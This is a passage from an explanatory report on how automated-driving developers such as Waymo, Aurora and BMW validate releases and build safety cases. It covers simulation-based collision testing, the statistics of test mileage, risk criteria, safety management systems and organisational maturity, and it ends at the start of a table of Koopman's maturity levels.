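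Waymo scores the number of collisions and the number of serious injury events. The collision count leaves out collisions in which the ADS vehicle is stationary or takes the impact only at the rear. An injury model estimates the probability that a collision causes an injury of level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). A collision between vehicles counts as a serious injury event if that probability is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

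The scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix fell into 35 groups, by type of conflict and type of road user. The ADS had to do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in every group, and again across all vehicles and all vulnerable road users. This stops good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians, but good and bad results can still cancel out within a group. Suppose that in a group of 370 scenarios, the ADS avoids 25 collisions that NIEON has, but has 20 that NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, avoids. The ADS passes because it has five fewer collisions overall.

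The release for San Francisco and Phoenix passed an evaluation of more than 13,000 scenarios. Kusano and colleagues do not give the margins, which matter because the simulation's results vary between runs. When they ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software, a group's collision score shifted by up to 1.5% of the group's scenarios (at the 95th percentile). With 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, that is five or six scenarios in an average-sized group. The hypothetical release that passed by five could therefore fail on a rerun.

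Waymo separately tested the library itself before the cars went driverless. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions from its road tests in which the ADS was responding to another road user. The library had no equivalent for 106 of them (25%), including 46 in which a vehicle left a parking spot or driveway in a way the library did not cover. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases. A quarter is a large share to miss, and the paper does not report a second check on new events, which would show whether the additions were enough.

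Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested NIEON on real crashes. They reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers from a ten-year period in Waymo's service area in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the driver who had to respond with the ADS or NIEON. In 16 conflicts, the ADS prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two collisions in 16 is too small to establish that the ADS is better. Waymo (2022) presented the study as a trial of the method that was not meant to set exact specifications. The study is better evidence that NIEON is a demanding standard, because NIEON prevented more than half of these fatal crashes.

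### What the method leaves uncovered

In these comparisons, NIEON starts from the situation the ADS has created. If the ADS approaches a crowd too fast, NIEON starts at the same speed, so the comparison does not penalize the approach. This complicates the scores. In San Francisco, a new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of pedestrian scenarios, although it braked earlier and harder where the old release had passed close by. The change also altered when NIEON began to react. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the release still met the criterion. That decision may well have been right, but the score alone was not enough to justify it.

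The 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues has a more systematic way to find what a method misses. It places each test of driving behaviour on five dimensions:

- Severity is how bad the harm could be.
- The role in the conflict is initiator if the ADS does the surprising thing that starts the trouble, and responder if another road user does.
- Behavioural capability means obeying traffic rules, staying out of conflicts, or avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun.
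- Functionality status is whether the system is working normally or in a degraded state.
- The level of aggregation is whether the criterion judges a single event or a total over many.

The four dimensions other than severity give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Collision avoidance testing covers the one in which an ADS in the responder role avoids collisions, with everything working, and is judged by an aggregate score. Within that combination, it covers severities from low to potentially high, with less confidence at the high end.

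The uncovered strip beside the car therefore falls outside the method. A car that pulls away while a rider is crouching beside it starts the conflict, and if mud has blinded the sensor, the system is also degraded. Other criteria have to cover these cases. The high-severity assessment includes conflicts the car starts as well as those it responds to, the road-rules criterion covers compliance, and hazard analysis and hardware tests address failures. Comparing a degraded ADS with a human driver is harder. Favarò and colleagues note that human drivers also have blown tyres, but that some ADS failures may have no human counterpart.

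The five dimensions do not reveal every gap. When an ADS stops hard to avoid a pedestrian, the car behind may hit it. Kusano and colleagues exclude such follow-on collisions because including them would require predicting what other drivers do. The dimensions miss this gap because none of them separates a first collision from a second. They also would not have shown that the scenario library lacked a quarter of the events from the road tests, because they classify what a method is for, not how complete it is.

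### Why mileage cannot qualify a first release

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO 21448 derives a test distance from a hazard. The standard's example is automatic emergency braking, which can brake for an obstacle that is not there. The developer uses the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers as a benchmark, and the acceptance criterion is that false braking happens no more often than that. The validation target is the distance that the test cars must drive without any false braking.

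If events happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the developer needs to drive enough miles without an event that a system with rate r would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rm) = 0.05 gives m = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r miles.

If r for deaths is 1.2 per 100 million miles, roughly the US average, the distance is 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million miles without a death. A thousand cars that each drove 200 miles a day would need almost three and a half years. A system twice as safe as the criterion would have only a 22% chance of completing that distance without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. A developer can decide in advance to allow one death, but the distance then rises to about 395 million miles. Extending the test after a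 death is not legitimate, because it gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

For a first release, the miles that count most are those without a human driver, but the company may not drive them until the release has qualified. The software also keeps changing, and strictly speaking a result applies only to the version that drove the miles. Kusano and colleagues say that collision avoidance testing has to finish within several weeks of choosing a release candidate.

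Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, call this problem the "approval trap". They describe how BMW qualified its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They avoid the trap by testing the parts of the system and calculating the risk of the whole. In their example, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, their estimated failure probabilities are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters, to reach the same estimate.

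The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose mud covers two of the sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. The true failure rate is then about ten times the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis and address dependences in later steps of their framework.

Counting events more frequent than deaths also reduces the test miles needed. If the limit were one minor collision per million miles, three million miles without one would be enough. Waymo's predicted collision risk criterion partly takes this approach, because it counts collisions of every severity, including simulated ones. But one of the studies in Thomas's review suggests that a low rate of minor collisions does not guarantee a low rate of deaths.

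Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing the test distance, including simulation, scenario tests and splitting a hazard into its causes. They found that all ten had substantial shortcomings or missing steps, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. The ratings are their own judgement and start from emergency braking. The difficulties are probably greater for a driverless taxi, which is a much more complex system. A developer therefore has to approve a first release based on a prediction of its safety, then check that prediction against the fleet's later record.

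### Safer than human drivers, or free of unreasonable risk

BMW's framework also gives a formula for the most familiar acceptance criterion, which is that an ADS should be safer than human drivers. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. Werling and colleagues require that

k × λ(system) < λ(human)

where λ is the number of injury events per hour of driving and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The condition has to hold separately for injuries of any severity, for severe or fatal injuries and for deaths, so a system cannot make up for extra deaths by causing fewer bruises.

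In one example, human drivers cause 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. Counting each outcome together with any more severe ones gives human rates of 900, 150 and 10 per billion hours. If k is 2, the system must stay below half those rates, or 450, 75 and 5. The mileage problem remains, because showing by driving alone that the death rate is below 5 per billion hours would take 600 million hours without a death.

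Absence of unreasonable risk is a broader requirement, and a positive risk balance is one way to quantify it. ISO 21448 lists others, including a French principle that a new system should be at least as good overall as existing ones, and the rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which Britain applied to North Sea platforms. A developer who uses only the balance can miss risks that most people would call unreasonable. Suppose human drivers injure 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians over some distance, and an ADS injures 30 occupants and 45 pedestrians. Total injuries fall from 100 to 75, but pedestrian injuries rise by 50%. This is why Waymo sets criteria for both totals and single events, and scores pedestrians and cyclists separately.

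A comparison with human drivers also depends on which drivers are chosen. Waymo argued in 2020 that outperforming drunk, speeding or drowsy drivers is too weak a criterion, because an ADS avoids those errors by design. An average over all drivers still includes drunk ones. The average also has to come from similar driving. Deaths are rare in traffic jams, so a system that only operates in jams could beat the death rate for all roads without being safer than human drivers in jams.

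Werling and colleagues exclude collisions that other road users cause and that the system cannot prevent. This is reasonable if the rate for human drivers excludes the same collisions. Otherwise, the comparison favors the system for reasons unrelated to how it drives.

The European benchmark is a competent and careful driver rather than an average one. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) says that how to quantify this benchmark remains an open question. It describes a method in which expert assessors ride along and rate people's driving. So far there is a proof of concept for keeping distance on a highway, and extending it to other scenarios and to Europe's various driving cultures would be a large job. NIEON is a more developed answer to the same question, but it covers only the seconds after somebody else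 has caused a conflict.

### Criteria without published targets

Waymo's twelve published criteria have no numerical targets, and the high-severity criterion has an X where a percentage would go. Favarò and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, and that they first need to discuss more precisely which measures can be combined into an overall residual risk. Waymo sets internal targets before each evaluation, and senior staff approve them. In 2020 Waymo gave a more commercial reason for withholding details of collision avoidance testing, saying that its specific scenarios and metrics were proprietary.

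The objection is that a release cannot fail a criterion that has no target. Favarò and colleagues themselves say in their 2023 paper that acceptance criteria, whether qualitative or quantitative, need a measurable target before anyone can determine readiness. Two companies could adopt all twelve criteria and still accept very different levels of risk. Op den Camp and de Gelder report that road authorities want unambiguous results that they can explain to politicians and the public, which is difficult if the targets are secret.

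Part of the disagreement is about whether total risk can be calculated. Waymo holds that a fully quantitative sum over so many different sources of harm is not currently achievable, so its staff combine the results by judgement. BMW calculates a total by simulating each hazardous scenario and adding up the injury rates. In BMW's paper, Werling and colleagues argue that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative analysis. Their system's task is easier, though, because far fewer kinds of accident can happen in a slow motorway queue than on a San Francisco street. They also do not publish real targets in the paper, and they warn that their example numbers sacrifice some realism for clarity.

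Waymo's reason is more convincing for some criteria than for others. An outsider could learn little from a pass mark for collision avoidance testing without the scenario library and NIEON's intercepts, because the same score is easy to reach on one set of scenarios and hard on another. But an outsider could interpret a limit on collisions per million miles at each level of severity without that information. Regulators could compare the limit with human crash rates before a launch and with the fleet's record afterwards, and Waymo could publish it without disclosing any scenarios.

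## Deciding what the safety case does within the management system

If a company already uses an SMS to manage risk and a safety framework to judge each release, it has to decide what a safety case adds. Waymo treats the case as a product of the SMS and uses it to check the framework. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, puts the case at the top and treats the SMS as part of the evidence. New United Nations rules make the SMS and the case separate requirements, so that an authority can examine each on its own. The choice affects who owns the case, whether it can stop a release, and who notices when staff do not follow a process that seems sound as written.

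### A new city and an understaffed team

Suppose the ride-hailing company expands to a new, wetter city (the numbers are invented). Its six field-monitoring analysts can each review 20 fleet reports a day. The old city produces 110 reports a day, so the team meets the company's rule that somebody reviews every report within 24 hours. The new city adds 40 a day, but the company hires no more analysts. The team now receives 150 reports a day and can review 120, so the backlog grows by 30 a day. After 40 days, 1,200 reports are waiting. If the team reviews them in the order they arrive, a new report about mud on a sensor waits ten days.

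The written process is as sound as before, but the staff can no longer follow it. All the reports go into one queue, so the delay also affects the old city, where neither the cars nor the streets have changed.

### Waymo's case as a check on the framework

In their 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues distinguish the safety framework, which qualifies each release, from the safety case, which assures the framework by giving reasons to believe that its decisions are correct. This separation is practical for a company whose software changes often, because one safety case can cover many releases as long as the methods stay the same.

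An assurance team, independent of the people who run the qualification methods, writes the safety case but has no vote on releases. For each release, the owner of each method reports the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. In 2023, Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars in Arizona and California while still developing the case. The case therefore does not block a release by itself, although a problem that the assurance team finds could lead the board to block one.

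Most of the protection in the new city would come from the framework. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes new assessments of risk and readiness when the company begins to drive in a new city. Separate reviews check whether the company can support the larger service and handle incidents, and the field-safety criterion includes regular evaluation of the monitoring programme. If any of these revealed the staffing problem, the board could reduce the planned mileage instead of cancelling the launch, because it also decides how many miles the fleet may drive in each city. At a quarter of the planned mileage, the fleet would produce about 10 reports a day instead of 40, and the six analysts could just handle 10.

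If the reviewers read only the written procedure, the launch goes ahead and the safety case is the remaining safeguard. Its conclusion is that the risk will stay acceptable if the framework receives "consistent and rigorous application", so Waymo's test of whether evidence is credible includes how consistently staff carry out a process. An auditor who compared actual review times with the 24-hour rule would find the backlog quickly. But an audit may be months away, and the analysts who would normally spot trouble in the new city are the ones who have fallen behind.

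The five-element proposal follows the same arrangement, with the safety case as one product of assurance. Wichner and colleagues stress that assurance is much broader than the safety case. Wichner works at Waymo, so their agreement is not independent support for Waymo's approach.

### Aurora's case as the top-level argument

The top-level claim in Aurora's safety case is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) describes five branches below it, which cover normal driving; faults; continuous improvement; misuse and unavoidable events; and the company's trustworthiness. In its slides, Aurora (2024) counts 460 claims and includes the SMS, organizational processes and backup plans among its examples of evidence.

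Aurora derives a separate safety case from this framework for each kind of operation. For example, the case for trucks supervised by a person includes claims about hiring and training vehicle operators. The driverless case replaces these with a claim that the truck can bring itself to a safe state after a fault.

Each claim has one owner, who is responsible for getting the evidence completed. Beuse and Lieu, both of Aurora, admit that ownership is harder to settle when a claim depends on several teams. In the example, the claim that the company reviews fleet reports on time could belong to the head of monitoring, who knows about the backlog, or to the manager launching the service in the new city, who may not know about it.

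Aurora's safety case can block a release. In Future Transport-News' *The Lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora*, the company commits not to deploy a driverless product until it has a strong, evidence-based argument that the product is safe. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the case as how the company determines that its technology is acceptably safe. Beuse and Lieu add that the framework contains all the claims Aurora considers necessary for safe deployment, which, taken literally, means one failed claim is enough to stop a launch.

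The backlog leads to a failed claim only if the claim's owner attaches evidence of actual performance, such as last month's review times. The claim would look well supported if the owner attached the SMS manual with its 24-hour rule instead. On its blog, Aurora mentions internal audit reports confirming that staff follow established processes, which is the right kind of record. However, Beuse and Lieu expect the evidence for process claims to change less often than the evidence about the vehicle, so the safety case might still rely on an audit from before the expansion. That audit would correctly show that the team reviewed every report within a day at the time, but it would miss the backlog.

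Tying the case to a location only partly solves this. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from a British vehicle-engineering company, notes that some parts of a safety case, such as the review of hazards along a route, are specific to a place. It recommends doing much of the full-system testing there too, because even a slightly different junction can matter. A developer who follows this advice will examine the new city's streets closely. But the developer should also reopen the old city's case, because the same monitoring team serves both cities, and nothing on the old city's roads would prompt that review.

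UL 4600 is closer to Aurora's arrangement than to Waymo's. According to Wichner and colleagues, it covers safety culture and the vehicle's whole life cycle, so the safety case includes questions about management. They also note that it does not lay out a comprehensive SMS, so a developer needs another source to design one. The standard deliberately excludes road tests of human-supervised prototypes, and Aurora wrote its own claims for those.

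### The offshore version, with a regulator

In Britain, an offshore platform may not legally operate without an accepted top-level safety case. Under the current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a production platform prepares the case and normally sends it to the authority at least six months before starting up.

The case still has to show that the operator's management system is adequate. Under the 2015 regulations, this includes showing that arrangements with contractors are satisfactory. The case must also show adequate arrangements for audits by someone sufficiently independent of the system, who may be an employee. An offshore SMS has legal requirements of its own, because a schedule to the regulations lists what it must address.

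The regulations also require the operator to ensure that staff follow any procedures in the safety case that may affect health, safety or the environment. The operator can face criminal proceedings if they do not. If an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the operator must reduce that risk, suspend the activity if necessary, and notify the authority within 24 hours of acting. The authority can also order changes to the safety case. If it rejects the operator's proposed changes, it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating.

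Moving a production platform to a new location counts as a material change. The operator normally has to submit a revised case three months ahead, and the revision takes effect only once the authority accepts it. Under similar rules, the ride-hailing company would have to explain how it would monitor two cities before launching in the new one. If its case included the 24-hour rule, the company would be in breach within a week of the launch, once reports began to wait longer than a day.

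This would be a strong incentive to hire analysts, but also to write "promptly" in the case instead of "within 24 hours". The timetable suits a platform that stays in one place for years better than a fleet whose software changes often. The authority can shorten the three months, but a road regulator would need many assessors to keep up with several such fleets.

Aurora does not want such a mandate for automated driving. Beuse and Lieu argue that it could lead companies to write safety cases mainly to comply, rather than to examine themselves. The offshore managers who found their process unduly bureaucratic give this worry some support. Waymo, by contrast, proposed to the US Department of Transportation in 2021 that regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own detailed safety cases, according to the 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues. Aurora gives the safety case more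 power inside the company than Waymo does, but is more wary of giving it legal force.

### Separate duties under the UN rules

In 2026, UN negotiators completed two sets of rules for ADS, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. The proposed global regulation requires manufacturers to run an SMS, test the ADS in several ways, document a safety case, and monitor vehicles after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules. At a UN meeting in March, the record of which GlobalAutoRegs also reproduces, Japan's representative explained that both texts rely more on the SMS, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July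 2026.

The manufacturer is responsible for both the SMS and the safety case. Regulation 185 governs vehicle approval, so an authority that applies it should be able to refuse approval if either one is inadequate. Under the global regulation, whether a poor safety case can stop a release depends on the country. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, explains that each country implements the regulation through its own regulatory process.

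Auditors already examine an SMS separately under European Union law. S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD assessed the SMS that driving technology developer Mobileye uses for level 4 systems, and recommended it in March 2026. A separate audit lets specialists look closely at how a company manages safety, and prevents good driving results from making up for poor management.

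Both examinations can miss the same problem. The SMS auditors might visit the ride-hailing company a year before the expansion, when six analysts are enough. The safety case assessors might then study how the ADS handles the new city's streets and find nothing wrong. Both groups do their work properly, but neither checks whether six analysts are enough for the larger fleet. In-service monitoring should catch problems that the examinations miss, but in this example the monitoring has failed.

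An authority could close the gap by requiring a new check of the SMS whenever a service expands. Regulators are still adjusting this part of the rules. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed candidate amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they include harmonized provisions for SMS audits and an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

### Whether the case only restates the company's processes

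Favarò and colleagues (2023) describe Waymo's arguments as "a translation of existing processes". They present this as a strength because the case stays close to what staff do. The alternative is to write an argument first and then look for activities that fit it.

The objection is that such a case may be circular. For example, a company could write a procedure requiring analysts to review reports within 24 hours, then cite that procedure as evidence that its monitoring is adequate. This would give a reader who doubted the procedure no independent reason to accept it.

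Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that links goals to supporting evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cites the criticism that GSN focuses more on structuring an argument than on validating its content.

Aurora's approach is open to the same objection. One of its claims is that the company reviews prevailing standards and best practices and documents its adherence to them. The claim names no standards, so that Aurora can drop an outdated one without rewriting the argument. The evidence might be a procedure for surveying new standards and a library of those already found. A company could produce both and still choose undemanding standards. Beuse and Lieu partly answer this objection by also expecting evidence elsewhere in the case that traces the standards to vehicle requirements.

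Waymo replies by structuring its claims so that, for each acceptance criterion, the safety case must include an argument that the criterion is reasonable and that the company has credible evidence of meeting it. If a procedure sets a 24-hour limit, for example, the case needs an argument from outside the procedure for why the limit should be a day and not a week.

The sensor example shows what that argument could look like. Without the extra short-range sensor, the expected number of injuries was one per million departures. Suppose a new lens coating lets mud blind that sensor on every car, and the fleet makes 50,000 departures a day. If the company fixes the problem as soon as someone reads the first report, each day the report sits unread adds 0.05 expected injuries, and a ten-day wait adds 0.5. The company may decide that even a day is too long for reports of this kind. More generally,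 *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) calls for not just a collection of evidence but an argument that shows how each documented piece of work contributes to the absence of unreasonable risk.

The other part of the reply is to check that staff follow the process. Waymo uses internal audits and self-assessments for this, as part of the assurance function of its SMS. Such checks would expose the backlog because they can examine actual review times, which the written procedure does not contain.

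This answers the objection in principle, but the same company still chooses the criterion, argues that it is reasonable and audits its own staff. People can also carry out the audit badly. If the company is short of auditors as well as analysts, the case could stay convincing long after it stops being true. Evidence outside the company's control, such as an outside inspection or a comparison of actual crashes with the predicted number, is a better safeguard. Waymo's 2023 paper describes how the company builds its safety case but does not include the case, so outsiders cannot judge how well it justifies each criterion. Favarò and colleagues also concede that well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS.

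### Research since 2024

In 2024, Wichner and colleagues called for more research on the relationship between the SMS and the safety case. Much of the work since then has been about how to assess a case. AVSC (2025) issued a best practice on judging whether evidence supports a case's claims. Wagner (2026) presents a three-stage assessment method in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* and reports applying it to cases from several developers. In one step, the assessor traces a company's argument to safety cases that others have already reviewed, which helps avoid circularity by providing a reference from outside the company.

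*Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) comes closer to the question that Wichner and colleagues raised. It assesses the support for each claim in two domains. One is procedural and concerns how well the company has specified its processes, so the assessor has a reason to examine the SMS while reading the case.

Regulators have mostly treated the SMS and the safety case separately. UN guidance from November 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers SMS processes and the structure of the safety case as separate topics. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked for comments in July 2026 on updated voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the SMS as a possible chapter. None of this work compares the three arrangements or measures which one catches the most problems.

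A developer therefore has to choose by reasoning. A developer that frequently releases software has a good reason to copy Waymo's separation, because rewriting and reassessing the whole case for every release would be slow. It could still give the assurance team the power to hold back an expansion. It could also name an owner for the claim that monitoring works, and revise the case before entering a new city, as an offshore operator does before moving a platform. That revision should include a forecast of daily reports from both cities and the number that the monitoring team's analysts can review.

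## Judging whether the organisation is mature enough for a formal safety case

Safety engineers disagree about whether a developer in its second year should already be writing a safety case. Such a developer may not yet have records of how many fleet reports one city has produced and how quickly its analysts dealt with them, and it needs those records to forecast how many reports two cities will produce. Waymo began its formal case after years of using the methods the case describes, whereas defence engineers have long started theirs before a design exists. Some of the disagreement arises because engineers use "mature" and "safety case" to mean several things.

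### Five kinds of maturity

In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues separate the maturity of Waymo's technology from the maturity of its evaluation methods. Their 2025 paper adds the data behind the methods. With the company's processes and the organization that runs them, that makes five kinds:

- Driving technology: how reliably the ADS drives within its ODD.
- Qualification methods: whether the company has settled how each method works, and whether past results predicted what later happened on the road.
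- Data: whether there is enough from the right conditions, and whether two people who process it get the same answer.
- Processes: whether staff have clear procedures, follow them consistently and have seen them work.
- Organization: whether there are enough competent people, and whether managers act on bad news.

One kind of maturity can be high while another is low. Suppose a company's test cars drive well over 400,000 miles, and the safety drivers take control 200 times. An analyst reviews each takeover to judge whether the car would otherwise have hit something, and counts 12 such cases, or 3 per 100,000 miles. A colleague with the same recordings and instructions counts 20, or 5 per 100,000 miles. If the limit is 4 per 100,000 miles, whether the release passes depends on which analyst does the review. The data cannot yet support a claim, even though the driving and the method may both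 be good.

The monitoring team, by contrast, had a well-tested process, but the organisation did not hire enough people to run it. Maturity can also fall, for example when a company fits a new set of sensors. Its processes carry over, but much of its driving record no longer applies.

### Why Waymo began late

Favarò and colleagues start from the premise that Waymo's methods already existed. The company had described them publicly in 2020 and used them to guide its driverless launches in Arizona and California. Outsiders can check the publications but cannot see how consistently staff applied the methods.

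The next premise is that the methods, as well as the cars, were mature. Waymo had more than ten years of road experience, and the 2025 paper adds that the methods had been revised several times. Age alone is weak evidence of a method's quality, and it matters more whether anyone has checked the method. Waymo's library of collision scenarios lacked a quarter of the relevant events until somebody compared it with the road tests.

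Favarò and colleagues also want the safety case to describe what staff already do. That is difficult for a young organisation with few settled practices.

The paper concludes that a formal case was "the natural continuation" of Waymo's processes. That explains why the timing made sense for Waymo, but it doesn't show that starting earlier would have gone worse, and it doesn't give other developers a minimum level of maturity to reach. The paper notes that the right approach may depend on a developer's stage. A newcomer that copied the sequence could, like Waymo, be carrying passengers without a driver before it had a formal case.

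### Beginning before there is a design

Kelly (2003) reports in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that practitioners and standards increasingly reject leaving the safety case until the end. *Building a preliminary safety case* describes how British defence standards spread the work over several versions: a preliminary case after the review of the system's requirements, an interim case after the initial design and first validation work, and an operational case before the system enters service. For ships, the navy's safety handbook called for an outline even earlier, when officials presented their statement of needs.

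An early safety case can affect which design a project chooses. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the British Ministry of Defence's guidance on equipment safety, says that projects with several options should start a generic case and develop it for each one. At the next stage, ASEMS expects a report on the strengths and weaknesses of the recommended option. A ride-hailing company could do this with two sensor layouts, claiming for each that the ADS detects anyone beside the car before pulling away. If one layout leaves a strip uncovered, the company learns this while it can still move a sensor cheaply.

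In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) propose that developers of automated vehicles outline the safety argument at the start of every design iteration. They reason that developers have to communicate residual risk from an early phase, and so must examine as soon as possible whether they can argue that the system is safe. Their example is a driverless truck whose ODD excludes heavy snow. A generic template claims that the truck measures conditions correctly and recognizes when they fall outside the ODD. When they fill in the template for the truck, they add a claim that recognizing an exit triggers the manoeuvre that brings the truck to a safe state. Engineers who write that claim early can turn it into a requirement and a test. The example illustrates how an early argument could expose a gap, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

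Starting early also has drawbacks. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* points out that drawing argument diagrams alongside development takes time and makes changes harder. A company that moves its sensors three times in a year may rewrite the same branch of the argument each time. There seems to be little research on whether this effort leads to fewer accidents.

Most accounts of UL 4600 have the safety case start early in development. Beuse and Lieu describe the standard as a way to help ensure thorough attention to safety during design and throughout a product's life. Loba and colleagues cite an interpretation in which a company can build its product development on a UL 4600 case, whereas ISO 26262 could leave the case as "something to complete just before deployment". They add that ISO 26262 does let a company return to earlier steps, so the difference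 depends partly on how people use that standard. NASA's risk-informed safety case also evolves over a system's life. Favarò and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper that it supports decisions at each major review, where officials weigh safety against the system's other aims. The case therefore has to exist by the first review.

For a discussion of timing, Favarò and colleagues refer readers to a handbook from Applied Intuition (2022), a company that sells validation software. It sorts development programmes into three stages:

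- Early-stage programmes have usually defined their ODD and use case and keep a few requirements in a spreadsheet. They typically have no formal safety governance or release process, and they may track coverage only by counting tests.
- Mid-stage programmes are more than about two years from commercial service. They have some validation processes and count tests by type of scenario.
- Late-stage programmes expect to launch within one to two years. They measure how well their tests cover the requirements, the map, the range of each scenario and the conditions in the ODD.

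These stages describe what programmes usually have, which may differ from what they need. Applied Intuition warns against postponing validation work in the hope that it will get easier, and recommends laying foundations early and building on them gradually. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice is sensible and does not require a finished safety case at the start.

### A working argument and a formal case

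Kelly notes that some standards distinguish the safety case, as a logical idea, from the report that presents it. A company can own a document called "Safety Case" that contains no argument. It can also have reasons for believing a system is safe that exist only in people's heads. Some writers call these an implicit safety case, but *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) calls the term self-contradictory because a safety case has to be in writing.

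Under ASEMS, the safety case is developed from the concept stage onwards, while a safety case report summarizes it at a particular moment and records progress against the safety programme. Projects need a report at least five times: with the full business case, before the ministry accepts the system, before user trials, before production, and before service.

The two views are therefore partly about different documents. Loba and colleagues mainly discuss a working argument that engineers use and revise while they design, whereas Waymo's remarks on timing concern a formal case with complete claims, independent review and evidence from methods in use. A developer can begin the working argument at the concept stage and issue the formal case once it has the evidence.

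They still disagree about what to do when the argument needs evidence that no existing method produces. Loba and colleagues would treat the missing evidence as a reason to develop a method or change the design. A company that mainly writes down its existing practice may just record the gap as a limitation, and the evidence it already has can bias what it chooses to argue. ASEMS would require a safety case report before trials and another before service, so by its standard Waymo's formal case came late, however good the underlying methods were.

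The defence approach seems better on that second point. Passengers in a driverless car bear the risk from the first trip, and a company that believes its service is safe enough to launch should be able to write down why. Under ASEMS, the size of a safety case depends on the system's complexity and risk, so the first formal case can be short.

### New criteria that do not count yet

Even an experienced company has some immature methods. Favarò and colleagues (2025) write that each criterion matures in its own way, as does the data behind it. Staff may sort events by hand at first, and the process may later be automated. New or revised criteria often enter Waymo's framework for information only. They can count towards approval only after a "graduation process" with input from several departments.

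A company might wait to use a new criterion, such as one for dirty lenses, in release decisions until it can measure it reliably. Suppose staff inspect images from 10,000 departures by hand and find 20 cars with a badly obscured lens. An automatic detector flags 40 departures, but only 16 of them correctly, and it misses the other four cars. If the limit is 25 per 10,000, the release fails on the detector's count even though it passes on the hand count. Blocking the release would be a mistake, because the detector's errors caused the failure. Once the detector has improved enough to flag 21 departures, 19 of them correctly, the company can set a target for the next release and use the criterion in the decision.

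A company could also abuse this arrangement by keeping a criterion informative for as long as the results look bad. Waymo has not published the conditions for graduation or how long it usually takes. A developer should set both in advance and, until the criterion graduates, control the hazard some other way, for example by cleaning every lens before each shift.

Some measures may never need to become part of a formal safety case. Waymo's reviewers also see a "hillclimbing report", a set of frequently updated measures that show whether a software change has moved performance in the intended direction. Such measures can help engineers even if they don't show whether the risk is acceptable.

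Favarò and colleagues warned in 2023 that differences in maturity between an organisation's methods may show up in how detailed the safety case's arguments are. For example, the branch on collision avoidance might contain dozens of claims, while the one on depot work has four. A reader could take the short branch to mean that little can go wrong at the depot, when it may only mean that nobody has studied depot work much.

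A company can still issue a formal case with weak branches if it attaches limits, which ASEMS calls caveats, to those branches. ASEMS tells projects to ask who needs to know about each caveat, how to enforce it, and whether several caveats could interact. Suppose the company orders cars back to the depot in heavy rain because the lens criterion is still new, and also limits the depot to 30 cars because the washing process is new. Each limit is reasonable on its own, but if a storm sends 80 cars back, 50 will have to wait in the street.

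### Koopman's seven levels

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a scale in *Maturity Levels for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2022). It borrows from Maslow's hierarchy of needs the idea that basic needs come first. A company whose car keeps hitting things has to fix that to get its next round of funding, so planning maintenance comes later. Koopman names standards for some of the levels, and the rest of the evidence below is a suggestion.

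| Level | What the developer has achieved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic driving | The car completes a demonstration in a defined environment without hitting anything | Logs for a stated route, speed and weather |
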